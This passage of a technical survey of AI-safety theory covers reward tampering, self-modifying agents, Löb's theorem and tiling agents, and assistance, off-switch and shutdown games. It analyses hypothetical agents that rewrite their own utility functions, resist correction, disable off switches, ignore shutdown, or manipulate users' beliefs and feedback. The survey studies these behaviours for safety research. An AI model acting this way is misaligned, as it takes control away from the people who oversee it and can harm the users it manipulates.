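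These findings bear on the causal models' premise that the agent maximizes observed reward. The diagrams show what such an agent has reason to do, but training does not guarantee an agent like that. Uesato and his co-authors had already found that one can't always infer an algorithm's objective from its feedback. When they removed a correction term from their Q-learning method, it could converge on tampering even though the feedback was the same. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that, in language models, several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks. The o3 results suggest that the premise is partly true of some trained models, and that it can become truer as training goes on.

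### Labelling the reward function

The most serious limit on the causal-model approach, which Everitt and his co-authors acknowledge, is that reward function tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". The grid shows why. We can add the two numbers, $\Theta$, to the state alongside the positions of all the objects, and define a single fixed reward function on these larger states. The result is an ordinary MDP with the same moves, rewards and best policy. In this version the agent steps on a tile and afterwards earns 3 per step, much as a player in a game picks up a key and then opens a door. This counts as tampering only if someone adds to the MDP a declaration that two of the numbers in the state are the reward function and that the agent was supposed to stay off their tiles.

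The label is often easy to supply, because the designers wrote the reward program and know which computer runs it. For them, a diagram with $\Theta$ marked on it is a practical tool. The label is harder to supply when the feedback comes from people. Kumar and his co-authors describe a personal assistant that learns from user surveys and increases the magnification on the user's screen. This mostly serves the user, but if it makes parts of the survey harder to notice, it also changes the feedback. They concede that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to maintain its feedback mechanism. REALab can only measure how much corruption occurs and compare it with what a baseline agent causes.

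This does not obviously count in favour of new mathematics. Part of the label records what the designers wanted, and even a complete description of the physical world would contain that only if it included the designers and some way of interpreting them. A theory of embedded agents would need the same information. The other part identifies which piece of the world functions as the reward function. That is closer to a question of fact, like where an agent's boundary lies, and the tampering models assume an answer to it.

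## An agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor

An agent that can reach the program that computes its reward can probably reach the rest of its code too, including the part that chooses its actions. Standard models keep that part, the policy, outside the world. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, brought it within the agent's reach with one change to the usual model. Each action now has two parts:

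$$a_t = (\breve{a}_t,\ \pi_{t+1})$$

Here $\breve{a}_t$ is an ordinary action, such as a chess move, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that does not modify itself picks $\pi_t$ again. In a variant of the model, the agent picks its next utility function $u_{t+1}$ instead of a policy, and then follows the best policy according to that function. A utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and reward is a special case.

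The agent has to pick policies by name, such as a program's text, and some policies have no name. This is because a policy specifies which policy to adopt next after every possible history, so if the agent could choose any policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A Q-learning agent's actions change with experience, for example, but it follows a single fixed rule from histories to actions.

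### Three ways to value the future

Once an agent can change itself, "maximize expected utility" becomes ambiguous. Someone has to decide which utility function scores a future step, the present one or the one in place by then. Someone also has to decide whether the agent predicts its later actions from its present policy or from the policies it will really have. Everitt and his co-authors define three agents that settle these matters differently:

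$$\text{Hedonistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{Ignorant:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{Realistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t,\pi_{t+1},\ldots}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

In these formulas, $h_k$ is the history of ordinary actions and observations up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ lists the policies that the agent expects to choose its actions. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step by its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what its modified self would do.

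Their example is a chess program that plays through a text interface with a bug that lets it submit a command replacing its utility function with "return 1". Suppose that ten steps remain, that the present policy earns 0.6 per step, and that discounting is negligible. After the switch, every move scores 1, so the program has no basis for choosing good moves. Suppose its play then earns 0.1 per step by the original function, starting with the step after the switch.

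| Agent | Value of staying the same | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 1 = 10 | switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5 | stays the same |

By the original function, switching really is worth 1.5, and only the realistic agent gets that number right.

A theorem generalizes each row. For the hedonistic agent, always choosing "return 1" is optimal in any environment, because every term in the sum then equals 1 and the total is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible. In the worst case, the agent afterwards cares only about surviving to keep receiving this maximum.

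The ignorant agent predicts its future as if it will keep following its present policy, whatever policy it installs. Two policies that differ only in a self-modification therefore always have equal value to it, so it has no reason to damage itself or to avoid doing so.

The theorem about realistic agents is reassuring because it shows that if the initial policy is optimal by the realistic formula, every later policy the agent adopts will act as well as the initial policy would have, as judged by the initial utility function. To see why, suppose that an optimal action installed a successor that would act worse than the initial policy after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, keeping the initial policy would have had a strictly higher value, so the action was not optimal. The same argument applies at every later step.

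Everitt and his co-authors admit that good performance by realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the formula is just expected utility as measured by the initial utility function. The theorem is still useful because it covers every optimal policy, even one that breaks ties arbitrarily. It also allows harmless rewrites, such as faster code with the same behaviour. It does not rule out a successor that would choose badly in situations that never arise.

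The realistic agent resists correction, as does an agent that plans for changes to its goal under current-RF optimization. If its designers meant its utility function to improve as it learned, the realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove its tendency to explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

So far the standard tools work well. Adding one component to the action is enough to state the problem, expected utility gives a definite answer, and the proofs use only induction.

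### Earlier self-modifying agents

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes the self-rewriting agents from which current-RF optimization comes. A Gödel machine starts with some ordinary method for acting in its environment and a routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever it knows about the environment, and a utility function that takes the cost of computation into account. The routine looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When the routine finds both, the machine rewrites itself.

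The option of leaving the code as it is includes searching for other rewrites, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better one is not worthwhile. This is why Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal. But the machine must pass up any improvement it cannot prove is an improvement, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Schmidhuber did not worry about this, because he thought humans can't do much either when no proof exists.

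In 2011 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring let several AIXI-like agents replace their own code, in an environment that could read that code. They asked which agents would accept a "Simpleton Gambit", in which an agent makes itself stupid in return for high reward. The same year, Bill Hibbard proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent will not modify itself at all if it judges changes by its present utility function and makes them only for a strict gain. The 2016 theorem drops the requirement of a strict gain.

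### Small errors that grow

To use the realistic formula, an agent must know exactly what its successor would do in every situation it might face. The agent must also optimize perfectly and know which of its own actions modify it. The world must not react to the modifications themselves. This condition preserves the free policy assumption.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed the demand for perfection. They consider an agent whose choice at the start may fall short of the best by up to $\epsilon$ in expected discounted utility. If the agent can modify itself, the value it loses by step $t$, measured from that step onwards, can be as large as

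$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The proof takes two lines. Because the agent discounts the future, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ is a loss of only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when measured from the start. The agent tolerates any loss up to $\epsilon$, so $\delta$ can reach $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$, up to the maximum possible value of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, for example, an agent can earn at most 10. The possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and it reaches the full 10 by step 67. A similar agent that cannot modify itself applies the same nearly optimal rule at every step, so its possible loss stays at 0.01.

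The loss from mistaken knowledge does not grow in this way. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 0.2 in this example, however long it runs. The bounds for wrong beliefs and for a wrong discount factor are also constant over time. Such an agent acts on its almost correct knowledge and never installs a successor that it judges worse by that knowledge.

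These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to the bound, but they don't claim that a typical agent would. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody can correct it. The growth also depends on discounting. Someone who really cares as little about the distant future as the agent does never loses more than $\epsilon$ by their own standards. The result matters to people who want good long-run performance and use a discount factor only to make the agent's calculations manageable. For them, the 2016 guarantee does not extend to nearly perfect agents.

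Tětek and his co-authors call their setting dualistic because self-modification happens through special actions. They note that it may not be possible to define what counts as self-modification for an embedded agent without a clear boundary.

### Löb's theorem

A successor is most useful when it is more capable than the agent that builds it, but then the agent cannot predict everything the successor will do. Similarly, the programmers of a chess engine trust its moves because they know how it selects them, although they could not have predicted the moves. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called this reasoning about a smarter successor Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

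Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) covers a simple case, in which agents act only when they can prove that an action achieves their goal. The difficulty they found comes from a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let $T$ be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement "$T$ proves $\varphi$". This is itself a statement of arithmetic, because numbers can encode proofs. Löb's theorem is

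$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

If a system can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable in this system, then $\varphi$ is true", it can already prove $\varphi$. All of a sound system's theorems are true, so the conditional holds for every sentence, but the system can prove it only for sentences that it can prove anyway.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". In symbols, this is $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$.

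1. Suppose that $T$ proves $\psi$. Then $T$ also proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, which is what $\psi$ amounts to.
2. $T$ can check its own proofs, so it also proves $\Box\psi$. Putting the two together, it proves $\varphi$.
3. $T$ can carry out the reasoning so far, so $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
4. By assumption, $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. It therefore proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, which is $\psi$.
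5. Since $T$ now proves $\psi$, it proves $\Box\psi$ as well, and so it proves $\varphi$.

If $\varphi$ is a contradiction, $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ means that $T$ is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent with goal $G$ performs an action $b$ only if the system $T$ proves that doing $b$ achieves the goal ($b \to G$). The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same system.

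1. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent needs a proof that it leads to $G$. It therefore has to prove that whatever the successor does will achieve $G$.
2. The agent has read the successor's code. It can prove that if the successor does $b$, then $T$ proves $b \to G$, or $\Box(b \to G)$.
3. To finish, it has to get from $\Box(b \to G)$ to $b \to G$ for every action $b$ the successor might take.
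4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ supports that step only for those actions for which it already proves $b \to G$.

The agent therefore has to establish the effect of each action for itself in advance, which trusting the successor was meant to avoid. Adding to $T$ the principle that everything the enlarged system proves is true would not help, because the enlarged system would then prove every sentence, including contradictions.

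The successor in this argument can be an exact copy of the agent, or the same agent a minute later. Nik Weaver remarked in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that a machine considering a rewrite cannot, even before the rewrite, affirm that its reasoning is sound. A Gödel machine has the same difficulty if its new code will keep making rewrites based on proofs, because it has to prove something about its whole future after the rewrite.

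An MDP cannot usefully represent an agent deciding whether to trust a rewritten version of itself or a successor. A modeller can put the successor's theorem prover into the state, but the optimizer outside the model computes the best policy from the consequences of every policy, so trust plays no part in the choice. No variable represents what the agent can and cannot prove. The critics of standard models are right about this half of the problem. However, the missing mathematics already existed in logic, where people had studied provability for decades before anyone applied it to self-modifying agents.

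*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) criticizes standard models more broadly. Game theorists, philosophers and computer scientists commonly describe what agents know and believe with logics such as S5 and KD45. The paper shows that these logics become inconsistent once they contain self-referential sentences, and concludes that models built on them are unsuitable for reflective agents. It offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem. The criticism does not apply to most uses of the old logics, which never include such sentences.

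### Tiling agents and partial remedies

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called an agent design "tiling" if it can approve successors of the same design, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, uses the term for any set of properties that an agent will preserve in its successor whenever both agent and successor have them.

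The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker system than its parent's. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the principle that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. An agent that reasons in $T_1$ can then approve a successor that reasons in $T_0$. An agent whose system adds ten such layers to $T_0$ can start a line of ten successors, but the last one cannot approve a successor of its own.

According to Weaver, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. Benja Fallenstein proposed another approach, parametric polymorphism. All the agents use the same system, with a constant $\kappa$ that stands for an unspecified whole number. If the system proves a statement about $\kappa$, an agent may conclude that the statement holds for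 $\kappa - 1$. This is weaker than full self-trust, and weak enough that Löb's theorem does not rule it out.

In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented related ideas in HOL, a family of programs for checking proofs. Their version assumes that $n$ very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. If a statement is provable by assuming that $n$ of these sets exist, it is true provided $n+1$ exist. A suitable model problem is an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. They built part of what such a system would need but did not produce a working example.

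### Do real systems need proofs?

Successful AI systems learn from data and do not choose their actions by proving theorems. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard added that a proof about the real world must start from assumed probabilities about the environment. The proof's conclusion is then no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions.

Open Philanthropy recorded similar doubts when it considered a grant to MIRI and asked outside experts and its own advisers to assess three of MIRI's papers. In *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's work called it an important milestone towards analysing systems that have some understanding of themselves, but complained that nobody had tried it on an actual self-updating program.

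Two internal reviewers questioned whether the obstacle mattered. One expected it to disappear for an agent that judges its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use, such as how often it has been right. This reviewer also thought developers would probably have to train systems to reason well and then test whether they do. The other expected AI systems to use logic where it helps, but not for everything. This reviewer thought even a theorem-proving agent would have easier ways around the obstacle, such as trusting itself to some large finite depth, or being allowed to improve only certain components as long as each keeps some weak property.

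Soares (2016), replying for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, conceded that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the obstacle, since people more or less manage to trust themselves. MIRI used logic because it was the main tool mathematics had for reasoning about claims such as "this program outputs 7". MIRI had tried the modular approach and found it did not help. Soares thought a finite depth of self-trust would treat only a symptom of the underlying problem, which was that the best models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference.

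Soares continued to argue that a heuristic probably will not work well if it approximates a method that would not work, and that self-referential traps are not limited to logic. He attributed the remaining disagreement instead to how hard it would be to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and to how much basic research could influence which kind of AI came first.

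The reviewers make the stronger argument about Löb's theorem itself. The theorem prevents an agent from being certain that all its successor's conclusions are true, but a sensible agent would not require certainty. High confidence in each successor still leaves a problem over a long line of them. If each handover succeeds with probability 0.999, independently of the others, and nobody repairs failures, the probability that all of a thousand handovers succeed is about 37 percent. A theory of self-trust for uncertain agents would have to explain how evidence or correction stops such errors from accumulating, and neither the reviewers nor Soares offered one.

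### Self-improving systems in 2025 and 2026

Language models can now propose changes to their own code and prompts, and an automated check often decides whether to accept them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no check can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if it must always finish and handle arbitrary programs.

Suppose a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. A check is meant to accept an update exactly when it would raise the score. Someone proposes an update that runs the check on its own code, then outputs 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. A randomized check that errs at most a third of the time cannot exist either, nor can a search that returns an improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one.

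None of this requires the agent to reason by proof, which supports Soares's point that self-referential traps are more general than logic. The tools are again old, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the result about checks as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem of 1953. The practical threat is also limited. A check that rejects every update never accepts a bad one, and a cautious check can accept only the updates it verifies. If designers limit how long each test runs and how many proposals they consider, exhaustive testing finds an update that improves the limited test's score whenever one exists. But Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates that each raise the test score and lower the true score.

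Other recent results also concern what happens after an update passes its check. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) studies programs built around a fixed language model. In one of its constructions, two systems start out the same, each solving one of four tasks. Both make the same validated update and then solve two. One of them can then improve to three, while the other never improves again, and nothing measured at the time of the first update distinguishes them. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers an agent that, somewhat like a Gödel machine, modifies itself when it can prove an immediate gain in utility. These modifications can destroy the conditions the agent needs to learn reliably. A Gödel machine has some protection against this because its proof must take the whole future into account.

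The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites the 2016 theorems and the work on tiling agents. It treats how safeguards will hold up as an open question when systems based on language models repeatedly revise how they improve themselves.

Research on tiling has moved away from agents that reason by formal proof. In 2025 Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved a tiling theorem showing that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it follows updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy in advance instead of one action at a time. The theorem assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every consequence of what it knows. If such an agent has its successor's code, it knows everything the successor will do, so this assumption brings back the perfect foresight of the 2016 theorems.

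An unsigned 2026 note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to remove it. Its agent estimates the value of its options and improves the estimates with experience, and the apparent advantage of self-modification shrinks to zero on average over time. The main version of the result still requires the agent's actions after different observations to be statistically independent. Another version instead requires the agent to explore.

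According to MATS's profile *Abram Demski*, Demski's current project uses logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical claims and revise them as they compute. One inductor represents humanity's scientific and philosophical progress, another represents the progress of AI, and the project studies when one should trust the other.

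## A robot that learns preferences from a person it can influence

Designers often cannot write down what they want, so they would like a machine to learn it from people. The machine can then change what it learns by influencing those people, without altering its own code or reward function.

Inverse reinforcement learning cannot represent this problem, because it places the person outside the environment and the machine outside both. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls the usual assumption about the person "demonstration by expert", meaning that the person does the task as well as possible, as if no robot existed. The paper describes two flaws in the approach. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that adopts the reward function it infers will try to get coffee for itself, when it should help the person get coffee.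 The second is harder to fix. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher, since they never stop to show it where the spare coffee is.

### Making the person a player

Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players who share one reward. The game has a set of states, a set of actions $A^H$ for the person, and a set of actions $A^R$ for the robot. The next state depends on both players' actions. Both players receive the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where the parameter $\theta$ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act.

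In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. Suppose the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person with $\theta = 0.52$ who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. The robot would infer a clear preference for paperclips and make 90 more, for a total value of 47.84. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that they care about both and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Making one of each lowers the value of the person's own items by 0.04, but it teaches the robot to make items worth 3.2 more.

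"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that any such game reduces to a POMDP whose hidden states pair a world state with a value of $\theta$, which encodes the person's preferences. The game therefore needs no new mathematics. The model includes the person, and the robot can affect what they do. But both players have fixed boundaries, in that each has a fixed set of actions and no action changes $\theta$ or how the person chooses.

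What the robot should learn from an action depends on the person's whole policy, and a robot that has the wrong idea of that policy can be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one. To build shape A, the person has to place the next block at the side. To build shape B, they can place it at the side or on top, and the robot then fills the other position. Suppose the person wants A, to which the robot gives probability $b$. A robot that assumes an expert working alone expects a person who wants A to choose the side every time, and a person who wants B to choose it half the time. After seeing a block at the side, its probability for A is

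$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ was below one third, this is still below one half, so the robot goes on to complete B. A block on top would only have confirmed B, so the person has no move that gets them the shape they want.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that assumes the person chooses with the robot's response in mind. Someone who wanted B could have shown it by building upwards, so the robot now treats a block at the side as evidence for A. They prove that in a certain class of games this approach identifies the goal in a single step and is optimal. Critics have objected that such a robot depends more on whether its user means to teach.

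For most assistance games, the theory defines a best pair of policies, but nobody can compute it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that finding a pair guaranteed to earn more than about 63 percent of the best possible reward is NP-hard, even if every reward is 0 or 1. Approximations can still be useful. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that helps players in the building game Minecraft, where there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

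### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a very small assistance game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the action is worth $+2$ or $-1$ to the person, with equal chance, and only the person knows which. Acting at once yields 0.5 on average, and switching off yields 0. A faultless person allows the action only when it is good, so waiting yields 1. If the person instead makes the wrong choice with probability $p$, waiting yields

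$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)(2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,(-1) = 1 - 1.5p$$

This falls below 0.5 once $p$ exceeds one third, and then the robot does better by disabling the switch.

The robot has a reason to wait only if it is uncertain. If it were sure the action was worth $+2$, waiting would yield $2(1-p)$, and even a slight chance of human error would make acting at once better. Acting at once can be right. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. Their general result assumes that people choose approximately rationally and that the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

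They warn against treating the person as an ordinary part of the environment. If the switch goes off at random with probability $q$, like a lightning strike, waiting yields $0.5(1-q)$, which is never better than acting, because lightning strikes regardless of whether the action is good. But an ordinary random variable that depended on the action's value in the right way would give the same figures as a human player. The model needs a second player when the person's best choice depends on how the robot will interpret it, as with the paperclips.

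### When the robot is wrong or knows more

The robot calculates the value of waiting from its own beliefs, so an error in those beliefs can remove its reason to wait. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 or $-50$ with equal chance. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so a faulty robot takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it. The loss of 50 happens in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person is worse off on average for having the robot.

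Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. If the designers hard-code obedience, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. But a robot that can avoid the places where the instruction works will then avoid them. Rewarding it for accepting shutdown works if avoiding those places slightly lowers its expected reward, but fails if avoiding them slightly raises it, for example because the parts of the switch are useful for something else. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified piece of code, so that it still works when the robot's beliefs or its model of human reward are wrong.

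In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that a robot without errors can also have good reason to bypass the switch. In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the two can't tell each other what they know.

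| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best reply is to approve only on version 2.0, and the average value is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. If it runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the average is $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$, the best possible. So a perfectly helpful assistant acts without asking a perfectly rational person half the time. Garber and his co-authors prove that the assistant can always defer if the person knows everything it knows. If the person knows only part of it, however, giving them more information can make the assistant defer less.

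### Learning from data the robot can affect

In all these games the robot can stop a person from pressing a switch, but it cannot change what they want or corrupt their judgement. To see what happens when it can influence the evidence it learns from, Everitt and colleagues drew a causal influence diagram for a design they call direct learning. The agent tries to maximize $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ is what the user really wants. It never observes $\Theta_*$ and learns about it only from data $D_t$ that the user provides, such as answers, corrections or demonstrations. They adapt the three assumptions from their work on changing reward functions:

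- **Assumption 1′:** the data are private, so they affect the world only through the agent's actions.
- **Assumption 2′:** the data say nothing about how the world will change, because the user's preferences have no direct effect on its state.
- **Assumption 3′:** reward does not depend on the data themselves.

According to Claim 4, under these assumptions the only instrumental goal the agent can have regarding the data is to make them more informative about what the user wants. Every path of arrows from the data to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, so changing the data can help only by changing what the agent knows when it acts. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, such an agent goes straight to the user for correction if it knows the user is trustworthy. An agent that seeks information can still do harm, and Everitt and his co-authors mention one that forcefully interrogates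 its user.

Together, Assumptions 1′ and 2′ describe someone who tells the robot things and otherwise has no effect on the world. But real people act on their preferences. In an assistance game, the person's actions are the robot's evidence, but they also move objects around, which breaks Assumption 1′. The robot may then have an incentive to influence the person's behaviour because of its physical effects.

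Direct learning also needs a formula for how likely each piece of data is, given what the user wants, the state of the world and the agent's action. The agent can't learn this formula from experience, because it never observes $\Theta_*$ or the true rewards to check it against. The designers have to supply it. They usually derive it by assuming that people choose approximately rationally, but that assumption fails for data the agent has corrupted.

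Suppose the robot thinks a person is equally likely to want or not want some plan, and under its formula people answer truthfully nine times in ten. A "yes" then raises the robot's probability that the person wants the plan to 0.9. If the robot has given the person a drug that makes them agree to everything, a "yes" is no evidence of what they want, and the probability should stay at 0.5. But unless the designers included the drug's effects in the formula, the robot will still move to 0.9. The robot has no reason to drug the person to get a "yes", because under its formula the drug doesn't make a "yes" more likely. But if it drugs them for some other reason, it will mistake their "yes" for strong evidence that they want the plan.

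### What the person would have wanted

Another design avoids the formula. The designers choose a fixed policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ that should have little influence on the user's feedback. The agent then works out which reward function the user's feedback would have produced if $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ had been in control, and maximizes that function. Everitt and his co-authors draw this as a diagram with two copies of most variables, one for what actually happens and one for what would have happened under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. The agent's actions change the actual world, but no arrow leads from them to the counterfactual reward function. In the drug example, the robot would have drugged nobody under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, so the worthless "yes" has no effect on its goal.

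According to Claim 5, if the original three assumptions hold, the agent's only possible instrumental goal regarding its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. The design requires the agent to know how users change the reward function in response to what they see. The agent can learn this by watching, since it can observe the installed reward function. But the way users make these changes must be stable, and it must be the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. The designers also have to find a policy that lets people express their wishes without manipulating them.

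A drawback of this design is that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. People often discover a mistake by watching what a machine does, and they would never have seen it under a passive policy. As a safeguard, Everitt and his co-authors suggest making the agent ignore future changes to its learning process when it plans. It then has no reason to resist if users replace that process with a simpler one.

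Both designs assume the person has settled preferences for the robot to discover. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They add the person's state of mind to an MDP as a variable that the AI's actions can change, and each state of mind has its own reward function. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob would rate this at $-100$, but once the AI has made him a believer, he rates each further exposure at $+100$.

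If the AI scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, it will convert him to conspiracy theories whenever it has more than two steps, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. If it scores every step by what Bob wanted at the start, it leaves him alone, but it would feed conspiracy theories forever to a Bob who already believed them when the AI arrived. Carroll and his co-authors compared eight such objectives. Every one either allowed influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that in many cases the AI could do nothing. They also found that the same influence, with the same numbers, can seem welcome when the example is given a different story. The problem can therefore be stated exactly in the standard model, but it has no answer until someone decides which of Bob's preferences count.

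### Shutdown games

A less ambitious aim is to make sure that people can stop the machine safely. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, modelled this with causal influence diagrams that Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls shutdown games. The AI makes a decision $D_1$, which may influence the person. The person then makes a request $H$, where $H=0$ means "shut down". The AI makes a second decision $D_2$, which affects whether it and any agents it has created really shut down ($S=0$), and this affects the person's utility $U$. Three conditions matter:

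- **Obedience:** the system always shuts down if asked, or $P(S=0 \mid \text{do}(H=0)) = 1$.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they can expect to be worse off if the system continues.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down would not leave the person below a neutral level of utility on average, or $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$.

If all three conditions hold, the system does not leave the person worse off on average. The vigilant person asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and the obedient system complies. The person therefore does at least as well as if the system had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an average benefit of at least zero. Without caution, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

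Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot that some users like and others don't. Under one policy, the chatbot manipulates the user's request, works out what the user really values, and then does the opposite of what the user asked. It shuts down exactly when it should, so its results are good. But if the user had simply wanted to be obeyed, its score would have been $-1$, worse than shutting down. Requiring the system to be obedient and the person to be vigilant rules out such policies. Carey and Everitt prove that these two conditions hold exactly when the system would still do at least as well as shutdown if the person's values and requests had been different, provided the change did not make the person less vigilant.

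This model treats the person as an ordinary variable, $H$, which can depend on the AI's behaviour in any way, whereas an assistance game needs a player who chooses reasonably well. But the definitions of vigilance and caution contain $U$, the person's true utility function, and as Carey and Everitt acknowledge, designers who had $U$ could build a machine to maximize it directly. Their conditions also allow some manipulation. A system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as people gained overall.

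### The person is embedded too

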